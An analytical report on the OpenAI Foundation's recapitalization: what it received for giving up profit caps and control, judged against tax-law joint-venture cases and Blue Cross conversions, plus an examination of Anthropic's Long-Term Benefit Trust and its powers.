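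Stricter rules apply to private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. They can't make most deals with insiders, even at a fair price, and generally can't hold more than 20 percent of a business's voting stock, counting their insiders' shares. The OpenAI Foundation might struggle to meet that limit if it were a private foundation, but Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity despite its new name. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2025) criticises US law for letting nonprofits other than private foundations control businesses with few safeguards against the influence of outside investors.

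### What counts as control of a joint venture

In the 1990s many charity hospitals moved their operations into joint ventures with for-profit chains. A critic quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Rules on Hospital Partnerships* said that the chains were getting as much control as full owners for about half the price of a takeover. The IRS responded with *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998), which explained how it would treat two imaginary hospitals. Each had put all its operating assets into a venture and received a share equal in value to what it contributed. One kept its tax exemption and the other lost it, for reasons unrelated to price.

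The table adds two real cases and a later IRS ruling about a university.

| Case | Charity's seats on the board | Duty to put the charity's purpose first | Who runs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital that passed, 1998 ruling | 3 of 5 | Yes, overriding profit | An unrelated firm, for five years, renewable only if both sides agree | Keeps its exemption |
| The hospital that failed, 1998 ruling | 3 of 6 | None | The partner's subsidiary, which can renew its own contract | Loses its exemption |
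| Redlands, 1999 | 2 of 4 | None | The partner's affiliate, for at least 15 years | No exemption |
| St. David's, 2003–2004 | Half | The manager must meet the standard for charity hospitals | The partner's subsidiary, until 2050 | Appeals court doubted its control; jury let it keep its exemption |
| The university, 2004 ruling | 3 of 6 | The venture can do nothing that endangers the university's exemption | The venture itself, with the university deciding what it teaches | Keeps its exemption |

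In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, the U.S. Tax Court gave a California charity little credit for its vetoes. The charity's only activity was its share in a surgery centre. It had blocked several proposals to expand the centre's services, but it couldn't make the centre offer a new service that the community needed without a vote from the other side. In the IRS's example of an acceptable arrangement, the charity could do so with its own three votes.

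The financial terms favoured Redlands. Its parent organisation put in about 37 percent of the capital and received 46 percent of the profits. Redlands still lost its case because its partners had no obligation to put charity ahead of profit and it couldn't make them do so.

The charity also had no clear means of monitoring the centre. It had almost no resources apart from its investment, and its president was one of the venture's four directors. An agreement under which the charity's parent checked the quality of care ended after a year, and there was no evidence that anyone negotiated a replacement. The judge treated this as vivid evidence that the charity lacked effective control.

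One problem in the IRS's example of a venture that fails the test was that the charity's directors would have learned about the hospital mainly from its chief executive and finance chief, who had both worked for the for-profit partner. In *Update on Health Care Joint Venture Arrangements*, a training text for IRS staff, Salins and Friedlander recommended looking at who actually makes the recommendations that reach the board. They doubted that changing one term, such as the manager's right to renew, could make such a venture pass.

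St. David's, a hospital charity in Austin, Texas, formed a partnership with HCA, a chain with 180 hospitals. On paper, the charity had more protection than Redlands. It could block any board decision, dismiss the chief executive, and cancel the manager's contract if the manager endangered its tax exemption. It could also ask to dissolve the partnership if a change in the law threatened that exemption.

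In *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003), the Fifth Circuit doubted that St. David's rights in its hospital partnership with HCA added up to control. The chief executive was supposed to report each year on how much charity care the hospitals gave. Apparently nobody wrote such a report until the IRS began an audit, and St. David's didn't claim to have punished the chief executive. St. David's also couldn't credibly threaten to dissolve the partnership, because a non-compete clause would have shut both partners out of Austin for two years. HCA could have withstood that, but St. David's worked nowhere else.

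The judges sent the case back for trial, and in March 2004 a jury found for St. David's. The government dropped its appeal, and the case could have cost the hospital nearly $40 million, according to Health Law Blog's *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004). A charity with half the seats can therefore win. But the jury gave no reasons, as Mondaq's *Federal Jury Issues Taxpayer Favored Ruling in Whole Hospital Joint Venture* points out, so nobody knows which of the hospital's rights persuaded it, and the appeals court's reasoning is the better guide.

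The university in the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* (2004) kept its tax exemption for another reason. It set up a venture with a video company to run training seminars for schoolteachers, and the venture was such a small part of its activities that even an equal split of the board couldn't endanger the exemption. The university also owed no tax on its share of the income. An important reason was that it controlled the part of the venture that mattered to its educational mission. It alone approved the curriculum, the teaching materials and the instructors, even though the company chose the locations and the camera crews.

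These rulings concern partnerships, whose activities tax law treats as the charity's own. They applied directly to OpenAI's partnership from 2019 to 2025, and tax experts told Fortune in October 2024 that OpenAI might have reached or exceeded the limits of that structure. Since the recapitalization, the rulings have applied only by analogy, because a corporation is ordinarily a separate taxpayer. They are still useful because the judges were examining whether a charity could really direct a business in which investors had a stake.

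The Foundation's voting power compares well with that of all these charities, because it appoints every director of the company. Its position is weaker on the duty to put the mission first. That duty covered everything at the hospital that passed, but the company's directors have it only on safety and security issues. On other matters, replacing the directors might not help much. As Not For Private Gain argued before the terms were final, a replacement would owe the same duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests and might reach the same decision.

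The Foundation is weakest on monitoring. Most of its directors learn about the company by sitting on the company's board, and it has no known staff for overseeing the company. A judge who followed the reasoning in *Redlands* would probably accept that the Foundation had formal control and then ask how it used that control.

### When nonprofit insurers became businesses

Regulators have also had to decide what the public is owed when a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company. The best-known cases are the Blue Cross health insurers, many of which converted in the 1990s.

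Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a new for-profit company, WellPoint, and sold about 20 percent of the shares to the public in 1993. It kept the rest and argued that it owed nothing to charity, because the nonprofit still existed and hadn't converted. The state at first allowed this, then reversed itself under pressure from legislators and consumer groups. In 1996 the state secured a settlement worth more than $3 billion in cash and shares, which went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

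Other regulators refused conversions. CareFirst, the Blue Cross insurer for Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., wanted to convert and sell itself to WellPoint for about $1.3 billion. In March 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the plan as contrary to the public interest. He objected to the price, the way the board had run the sale and the large bonuses executives stood to collect from it, so a higher bid would have met only one of his objections.

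Premera, the Blue Cross insurer for Washington State and Alaska, offered the public more. It planned to give all its initial shares, estimated at the time to be worth perhaps $500 million or more, to charitable foundations. Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, rejected the plan in July 2004. He was concerned that a for-profit Premera would raise premiums in the eastern part of the state, where it dominated the market. He also objected to restrictions on how the foundations could vote and sell their shares, which reduced the shares' value.

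The coalition that petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 compared OpenAI with these insurers. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit wasn't converting, and that the earlier cases had relied on statutes about health facilities. OpenAI is right about the statutes, which don't bind an AI company. Its other argument is less convincing, because Blue Cross of California also said that it hadn't converted, and also kept a controlling stake in its business. The comparison is most useful for showing how regulators judged value. They considered the headline sum, what the charity could do with its shares, and what would happen to the public the insurer had served.

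### Free services from the company

Free services that the company gives the Foundation raise few of these problems, because the federal limits restrict value leaving a charity. Even the strict rules for private foundations let an insider supply goods and services free of charge if the foundation uses them only for charitable purposes.

The risk is that the Foundation might serve the company's interests in return for free staff. Suppose the company lends it ten policy experts, who write a report against a safety bill that would cost the company $500 million a year. If the Foundation publishes the report and sends its staff to lobby legislators, it is doing the company's work with charitable money. This is a problem even though the experts were free, because the company gains from the campaign. Tax law also limits how much a charity may lobby, whoever benefits. The Foundation could defend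 the report if independent people had chosen the topic and reached the conclusion for reasons connected with the mission.

Publicity is a milder case. The Foundation can thank the company for free software, and the company can enjoy the goodwill. A programme that required hospitals to buy the company's products for five years would be much harder to justify, because it would create customers for the company. The company might also gain more than it gave if it offered a hospital free use of a model and kept the hospital's patient records to train the next one.

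A charity's dependence on a for-profit company can be a problem even if every price is fair. The 1998 IRS ruling summarises *est of Hawaii* (1979), a case about a nonprofit that had contracts with several for-profit organisations in the est movement, which sold self-improvement training. The for-profits had no formal control of the nonprofit and received reasonable payments, but the Tax Court found that they could use it as an "instrument" for their own purposes. The Foundation, by contrast, controls the company. But if the company's lawyers drafted the Foundation's contracts and the company's staff chose its grants, the Foundation could end up in a similar position without paying the company anything.

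The tests would be much harder to pass if the Foundation gave up its access. Under the California agreement, the Foundation can end the Support and Services Agreement by written consent. If it did so without getting anything in return, the company's other shareholders would gain, and the Foundation would lose something that Delaware counted as part of its fair treatment. The attorney general could treat this as a waste of charitable assets, and the IRS could treat it as private benefit. Because the boards overlap, the directors would also have difficulty invoking the business judgment rule.

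The company's investors could complain that the terms are too generous to the charity, because the Foundation controls the company and receives free services from it while the other shareholders bear most of the cost. Delaware courts developed entire-fairness review largely to protect minority shareholders from this kind of arrangement. The investors would have a weak case against access that was part of the recapitalization, since the promise was public and most of them have presumably accepted it. They would have a better case against a new and more generous contract, so the company's directors have a legal as well as a commercial reason to insist that each request fits the agreement.

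### What a fairness opinion covers

Boards often buy a fairness opinion before they approve a large deal. A financial adviser estimates a range of values from cash flow forecasts, the share prices of similar companies and the terms of earlier deals. If the price is within the range, the adviser writes that it is fair "from a financial point of view". The adviser normally relies on management's forecasts without checking them, and states that the opinion isn't advice on whether to do the deal.

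A fairness opinion is useful evidence of a fair price, but its quality depends on who commissioned it and how. In *Weinberger*, UOP's adviser prepared its opinion in a few days and brought a draft to the decisive meeting with the price left blank. Advisers often receive part of their fee only if the deal closes. *The Mask Comes Off* noted that OpenAI had hired Goldman Sachs during its earlier negotiations with Microsoft, but that this didn't mean the bank was arguing for the nonprofit's board.

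Even a careful fairness opinion can't determine whether a sale serves the charity's mission. Suppose a charity that exists to improve rural health care owns software that reads medical scans, and an adviser values the software at $80 million to $120 million. One buyer offers $110 million. Another offers $90 million and promises rural hospitals free use of the software for twenty years. The adviser could call either price fair from a financial point of view because both are in the range. The second offer is probably better for rural patients, but the opinion would give the board no reason to choose it. The first price would be just as fair financially even if that buyer planned to stop selling the software to small hospitals.

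The charity's directors have to make that judgement themselves. They could put a rough value on the promise by estimating how many rural hospitals would use the software and what those hospitals would otherwise pay. If 100 hospitals would each pay $50,000 a year, free use would save them $5 million a year, or $100 million over twenty years before discounting for the delay. The adviser's range would leave out these savings because they go to the hospitals and not to the charity.

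OpenAI's representation to California about the recapitalization is worded like a fairness opinion and has the same limits. In Delaware, Attorney General Jennings's financial adviser could check the valuation, but she and her lawyers had to judge whether the new structure served the mission.

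## What was the nonprofit paid for what it gave up, and was it enough?

In the recapitalization, the Foundation received about 26 percent of the company's shares, a warrant for more shares and a promise of free services. It gave up its claim to any value above the profit cap and part of its control over how the company operates. Nobody has published a value for the free services, so public debate over whether the Foundation got enough is mostly about the shares, the warrant, the cap and the lost control.

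### The shares

When the deal closed, OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, implying a value of $500 billion for the whole company. Six weeks earlier, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, had promised a stake of more than $100 billion. The Foundation's tax return, which the New York Times reported on 1 December 2026, valued the shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and the rights to more shares at $26.8 billion. The total of about $167 billion made the Foundation the largest US charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University, according to an extract of the Times report on Slashdot.

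The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since the closing, because selling new shares reduces existing shareholders' portions. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money (Avcioglu, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, 2026). The round raised $122 billion, according to an anonymous web page, *The $852B Cap Table Mess* (2026). The new investors would then own about 14.3 percent (122 ÷ 852), cutting the Foundation's share from 26 percent to 22.3 percent. In a later round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the company had raised $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted by early December, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). That would leave the Foundation with about 22 percent, worth roughly $275 billion, whether or not the company raises the other $9 billion.

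This estimate assumes that the Foundation has sold no shares and has no contractual protection against dilution. New shares for employees would lower it further. The anonymous page gives 25.8 percent, but that is almost exactly the Foundation's share before the March round, so its author may have multiplied an old percentage by a new valuation. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion, which fits 22.3 percent better, since that share of $852 billion is $190 billion.

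The $275 billion could also shrink. OpenAI cut the size and target valuation of its latest round, and its annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

The Foundation's stake might also shrink if the US government takes a share of OpenAI. OpenAI has proposed that leading AI developers each give the government a 5 percent stake. If the company issued new shares for this, the Foundation would drop from about 22 to 21 percent, and every other shareholder's stake would shrink by the same proportion. If the shares came from the Foundation, it would drop to 17 percent and the other investors would keep the same percentage. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the shares wouldn't come from the Foundation.

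### When the warrant pays

OpenAI says the warrant will give the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of shares depends on how far the price is above the set price when the warrant expires in October 2040. On that wording, the Foundation would receive no shares from the warrant if the price rose twelvefold by 2032 but was only eight times the starting price in 2040. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, promised extra ownership as the company "reaches a valuation milestone", which sounds as if the Foundation might receive the shares as soon as the company got there. OpenAI's longer description is the better guide, though only the contract could settle the point.

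The trigger is also a share price, whereas Obsolete described it as tenfold growth in the company's value. The two would be the same if the company never issued another share. At ten times the closing price, the Foundation's original shares would be worth $1.3 trillion. If those shares are now 22 percent of the company, the company would have to be worth about $5.9 trillion, not $5 trillion, and each new funding round raises that figure. A tenfold rise over fifteen years is 16.6 percent a year. The price has roughly doubled so far, so it needs to reach 4.7 times its current level by 2040.

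PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) warned investors that they can't model the dilution from the warrant because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares it covers. The $26.8 billion in rights to shares on the tax return is almost certainly the warrant, and the standard formula for pricing options can turn that value into a rough number of shares. The formula needs an interest rate, here 4 percent, and an assumption about how much the share price swings. If the price typically moves by 60 percent a year, the right to buy a share in fifteen years at ten times its present price is worth about half the present price of a share, and the warrant would cover shares equal to about 10 percent of the company. At 40 percent a year, the right is worth about a fifth of the present price, and the warrant would cover about 24 percent. The Foundation would receive fewer shares than the warrant covers,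 because OpenAI says the Foundation gets only the value above the set price.

Obsolete quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the Foundation "could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars" at a valuation of $5 trillion. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, since a warrant that pays only the excess over the trigger price would pay almost nothing when the share price is just above it. Perhaps the Foundation can buy the shares for much less than the trigger price, or the source meant a valuation well above $5 trillion.

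OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 include a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and a "warrant liability", according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, attributed a charge of roughly $30 billion to the investors' interests. The rest might include a loss on the Foundation's warrant, but companies also issue warrants to other parties.

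### What the profit cap was worth

In 2019, OpenAI capped early investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Greg Brockman wrote at the time that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world.

Let V be the total value the company eventually produces for its owners, and C the sum of all the capped claims. Leaving out any capped interest of its own, the nonprofit got nothing under the old structure until V passed C, and V − C after that. Under the new structure it gets 0.26V at any value. The two are equal when V − C = 0.26V, so V = C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times C. The old structure was better for the nonprofit only above that point.

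The full schedule of caps isn't public, and the reports are hard to reconcile. Microsoft invested about $13 billion. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* describes its return as capped at 100 times its initial investment. That could mean $100 billion if the cap applies only to the first $1 billion, or $1.3 trillion if it applies to the full amount. In a scenario from Obsolete, OpenAI was worth $30.9 trillion and Microsoft's capped return was less than 1 percent of that, or under $309 billion.

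The table therefore uses two assumed values of C. The low value, $500 billion, is about $300 billion for Microsoft plus a guess of $200 billion for everyone else. The high value, $4 trillion, is 100 times roughly $40 billion, the sum of Microsoft's investment and the $26.6 billion that later investors could have reclaimed if OpenAI hadn't restructured. The high value favors OpenAI's side of the argument because it assumes the loosest cap for every investor.

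| Value of the company (V) | Old structure, C = $500 billion | Old structure, C = $4 trillion | New structure, 26 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $750 billion | 0 | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $6 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The old structure becomes better for the nonprofit above about $676 billion with the low value of C, and above about $5.4 trillion with the high value.

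A valuation is closer to an average over many possible futures than to a final payout, and the nonprofit's old claim paid only in the best of them. The $1.25 trillion at which investors now value the company therefore doesn't show that the nonprofit has already lost out under the low assumption. Suppose the company had a one-in-ten chance of ending up worth $5 trillion and was otherwise worthless. Its average value would be $500 billion, the valuation at closing, and the 26 percent stake would be worth $130 billion on average. The old claim would be worth $450 billion on average with the low value of C (a tenth of $4.5 trillion) and $100 billion with the high value. The old claim could therefore be very valuable even when the company's valuation was no higher than the caps. If the caps were low, a critic needs to believe only that OpenAI has a modest chance of being worth trillions.

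The nonprofit can sell shares now, whereas under the old structure it would have had to wait until investors had received their full capped returns, which might have taken decades. Not For Private Gain, which calls the restructuring a major loss for the public, accepts that the stake lets the nonprofit start spending sooner.

### Adding the warrant and dilution

The warrant makes little difference to the break-even point. With low caps it has no effect, because the break-even point is below $5 trillion and the warrant pays nothing until the company is worth at least that much. With high caps, a warrant that pays 10 percent of the company's value above $5 trillion would move the break-even point only from $5.4 trillion to about $5.5 trillion. If the company were worth $10 trillion, that warrant would add $500 billion, bringing the Foundation's total to $3.1 trillion, compared with $6 trillion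 under the old structure. A 24 percent warrant would bring the total to $3.8 trillion.

Dilution reduces what the Foundation gets from the new structure, but new investors would also have hurt the nonprofit under the old one, because their capped claims would have ranked ahead of its own. If the March 2026 investors had accepted a cap of only ten times their $122 billion, they would have added $1.22 trillion to C. With that added to the low value of C, and with the Foundation's diluted stake of 22.3 percent, the break-even point would be about $2.2 trillion instead of $676 billion.

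The caps may also have been loosening. *The $852B Cap Table Mess* repeats a report that OpenAI changed them around 2023 to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. The page is a weak source, and it is unclear whether the change covered every investor. If it did, it matters more than the warrant or dilution. The low value of C would grow from $500 billion to about $3.1 trillion by 2035, with a break-even point of about $4.2 trillion. The nonprofit would have gained from the cap only if the company had grown faster than 20 percent a year for a long time, so it would have given up much less in 2025 than the original promise suggests.

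### Payment for lost control

Critics argue that the nonprofit should have been paid for its control as well as for the cap. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi wrote that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, and valuable control rights that the deal would presumably gut. He estimated that a transaction at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, according to a summary in Transformer. He thought control alone was worth 20 to 40 percent of the company, according to Obsolete.

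That last figure is too high as a measure of the nonprofit's loss, because the Foundation still appoints every director and its safety committee can halt a release. The Foundation lost the partnership's overriding duty to the mission on ordinary business decisions, and the sole power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. If full control was worth 30 percent of the company and the Foundation gave up a third of it, the loss would be 10 percent, or $50 billion at the closing valuation. Only $80 billion of the $130 billion would then be payment for the cap. These fractions are guesses, but some deduction for control is reasonable, and comparing the $130 billion with the cap alone makes the deal seem better than it was.

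Musk's bid is the nearest thing to a market price for what the nonprofit had. In February 2025 he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for its assets, including its control of OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer and said that OpenAI wasn't for sale. The next month OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $300 billion, which would have made the 26 percent stake the nonprofit later received worth $78 billion, about $19 billion less than the bid. But Musk's offer was for everything the nonprofit had, whereas the nonprofit later received the stake and kept most of its control. The stake was eventually worth $130 billion, more than the bid, mainly because OpenAI's valuation had risen to $500 billion by October.

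The bid might have been higher or lower than what the nonprofit's position was worth. Musk was suing OpenAI and ran a competitor, xAI, so he could gain from making the restructuring more expensive even if he never bought anything. He also offered to withdraw if OpenAI dropped its plan to leave the nonprofit's control. But the board didn't invite competing bids, and an auction might have produced a higher price. The bid is good evidence that the nonprofit's position was worth many tens of billions of dollars before the deal, but it doesn't show that 26 percent was unfair.

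The financial advisers probably had better information than anyone outside. OpenAI says that independent advisers helped the Foundation's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Delaware's attorney general didn't object to the deal, so her adviser, Moelis, probably didn't find the price plainly inadequate. But Moelis's analysis isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what it assumed about the caps, or whether it treated the nonprofit's claim above them as an option on a very large success or as worth nothing at the time. That choice could change the estimate of what the nonprofit gave up by hundreds of billions of dollars.

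### Whether the caps kept investors away

OpenAI's main defence is that a smaller share of a much larger company is worth more than a claim on profits above caps that investors wouldn't accept. OpenAI wrote in a letter to California's attorney general, reported by Obsolete, that "many potential investors" had declined to join recent rounds because of its nonprofit governance structure. Altman defended removing the caps by saying they had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

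Investors wanted the change. Half of SoftBank's $40 billion investment depended on the restructuring and the end of the caps, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have become debt if the company hadn't converted. In total, $26.6 billion was at risk, so by 2025 keeping the caps might have meant repaying money that OpenAI had already planned to spend.

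But OpenAI had agreed to those conditions itself, and investors ask for better terms whether or not they would accept worse ones. The other half of SoftBank's money didn't depend on the restructuring. The complaint in OpenAI's letter was also about nonprofit governance, and the Foundation still controls the company, so the complaint is weak evidence about the caps alone. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times the capital invested doesn't really limit OpenAI's ability to raise funds. The arithmetic supports him for late investors, since someone who bought in at a $300 billion valuation would reach a 100-fold return only when the company was worth about $30 trillion, even without dilution.

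If the profit caps were too high to affect any plausible outcome, the nonprofit lost little when they were removed, but the caps also can't have deterred many investors. If they were low enough to deter investors, the nonprofit's claim to profits above them was valuable. Obsolete argues that nobody would spend political capital on removing a limit they never expected to reach. OpenAI can answer that investors also dislike complicated securities that are hard to value or sell on a stock exchange. That is true, even when a cap never takes effect. But a company could address that objection by giving investors ordinary shares and the nonprofit a much larger percentage or a more generous warrant.

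Altman's argument about competition has become stronger. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, around $7 billion more than OpenAI, according to a report relayed by NTV. OpenAI looks less likely than it did in 2019 to capture most of the value of AGI, the outcome in which the nonprofit's old claim would have paid the most. Still, OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation implies that investors think it could become much larger.

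The growth needed to compensate the nonprofit for removing the caps depends on C. With the low value of C, if the company would have reached $1 trillion with the caps in place, the nonprofit would have received $500 billion. For 26 percent of the company to be worth as much, the company would have to reach about $1.9 trillion without caps. With the high value of C, the nonprofit would have received nothing at $1 trillion, so 26 percent is a gain even without faster growth. OpenAI did raise far more after the change, including the $122 billion round, but investors also put large sums into its competitors. Anthropic, which never had profit caps, raised $81 billion in its stock-market listing, so it is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's growth came from removing the caps.

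On the public evidence, the Foundation was badly underpaid if the profit caps were low and fixed, but got a defensible price if they were high or rising quickly. The old partnership agreements would resolve most of this uncertainty, and OpenAI could publish the schedule of caps now that none of them applies.

### What the Foundation does with the money

A stake helps the public only if the Foundation spends some of it or uses its votes well. The nonprofit's spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after the for-profit arm took over the research, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 the nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions. Observer reported that its grants that year included $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and $1 million to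 an AI safety fund that has since closed.

The Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, nearly all of it to local nonprofits. That was about $1 for every $4,000 of its year-end assets. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had owned the shares for only nine weeks by then.

The 2026 figures are a better test. In the eight months to early December, the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. This suggests it kept its March promise of at least $1 billion over the following year, some months early. But $1 billion is only about 0.6 percent of the $167 billion the Foundation held at the start of the year, and a smaller fraction of what its shares are worth now.

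Private foundations in the US must generally pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The rule doesn't bind the OpenAI Foundation, which is still a public charity, but Not For Private Gain uses it as a benchmark. The paper calls the foundation's pace of giving surprising, since Altman has said he expects the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If the money is meant to prepare society for AGI, grants made after it arrives may come too late.

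There are reasonable arguments for going slowly. The Foundation's staff is small and new, and would probably waste a lot of the money if it tried to give away $8 billion in a year. Waiting has also been profitable so far, since shares worth $1 billion at the closing are now worth about $2.1 billion. But the same argument could justify never selling, and most of the directors who would decide on a sale also direct the company, which wouldn't want a large shareholder selling just before its listing. The Foundation also promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience without setting a date. At the recent pace of about $1.5 billion a year, giving that much would take nearly seventeen years.

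Some of the Foundation's spending may replace money the company would have spent anyway. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain noted that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute company money. If OpenAI's company would otherwise have done the same, the Foundation's grant saved it money, and most of that saving went to the company's other shareholders.

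## What does Anthropic's trust get, and what does it lack?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors but owns nothing it could sell or give away. Its single share of Class T stock has no claim on profits or on the company's value. Anthropic described the arrangement in the registration document it filed in October 2026, a few weeks before its shares began trading on Nasdaq.

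Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the trust an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust is meant to have five trustees, who vote the share as a unit. When Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined, it wrote that the trustees own no Anthropic shares and are independent of its managers and investors. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

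The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The others include Richard Fontaine, a national-security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist whose appointment in October CNA reported in *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. None of the four made a career in AI safety, although Paul Christiano, who did, was one of the first trustees in 2023 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

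The trustees can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They can only elect and remove the Class T directors, who could vote to dismiss him. Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, have to weigh shareholders' financial interests even on safety questions. They may delay a dangerous model, but the law doesn't require them to put safety first.

### The seventh director

Anthropic's board has seven seats. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) counts four for the trust and three that the founders effectively control. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten AP story, the trust elects three of its four directors by itself and nominates the fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders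 will probably control. HeadTopics is a weak source for a legal detail, but thezvi also found one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others, and Anthropic says in the filing only that the trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove these directors.

The founders' power comes from another special share, a single share of Class F stock held by Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own together. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors outside the trust's control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, and the majority decides. While all seven remain, four founders can therefore choose those three directors, however many shares the public buys.

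Suppose the trustees want to replace the chief executive for releasing a model too early, and the three directors elected by the founders support him. The trustees can fill their own three seats with people who agree with them, so the seventh director, whom both sides once accepted, has the deciding vote, as on any question that divides the trust from the founders. If that director sides with the chief executive, the trustees need the nominating committee's consent to remove the director, and the founders can block it. If the seat is empty, the vote is tied and the chief executive stays. The founders are limited too, because they can't put an ally in the seat unless the trust nominates one.

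Nasdaq normally requires a company's nominating committee to be independent of management. It exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trust's control of the board therefore helped give a founder a say over the trust's own nominee.

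### When founders and employees can overrule the trust

The founders can also dissolve the trust, but this takes the approval of all seven, according to NPR, and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block this, which protects the trust because the founders need only four votes to direct the Class F share on other matters.

It is less clear how much the shareholder vote adds. If the founders' 50.1 percent counted, they could decide the vote by agreeing among themselves. But thezvi concluded that the founders need the employees to overrule the trust, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees, so the vote probably follows different rules. Employees other than the founders will have Class E stock, which has votes only on limited matters. According to thezvi, they receive it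 almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

This arrangement gives Anthropic's staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in November 2023, when they reversed Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. He may be right that a sudden dismissal is less likely, since the trustees have to act through a board on which the founders have three seats. But Anthropic's employees could still threaten to leave, and they have more money at stake. They hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average, and less if the total includes the founders' shares. Allotting votes by charitable pledges weakens the financial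 motive somewhat, because employees can't spend shares they have promised to give away, but they may own other shares and may want their charities to be rich.

Before the filing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on unpublished terms. This is harder than it might have been because all seven founders must agree. But the critics were right that the founders and enough of the voting shareholders could dissolve the trust if they acted together.

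When most of the founders have left, the Class F share will lapse, along with the employees' Class E stock. After that, thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic. The board will also split into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, so outside investors will take longer to win seats.

### What the trustees can see

The trust's best-documented right to information is the one in Anthropic's charter as of 2023, which entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that might materially affect the business or its organisation (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). If the right survived the charter that Anthropic adopted for its listing, the trustees would learn of a merger in advance. The right would be less useful for a model release, which managers can decide without a board vote, and a notice doesn't include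 the test results behind a decision.

Anthropic's own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, filled some of that gap. From 2024, it required managers who decided to release a model with new dangerous capabilities to send the trust their decision and the supporting report before going ahead. But the company could change the policy, and rewrote it in February 2026, so a right to information is more secure in a charter or a contract.

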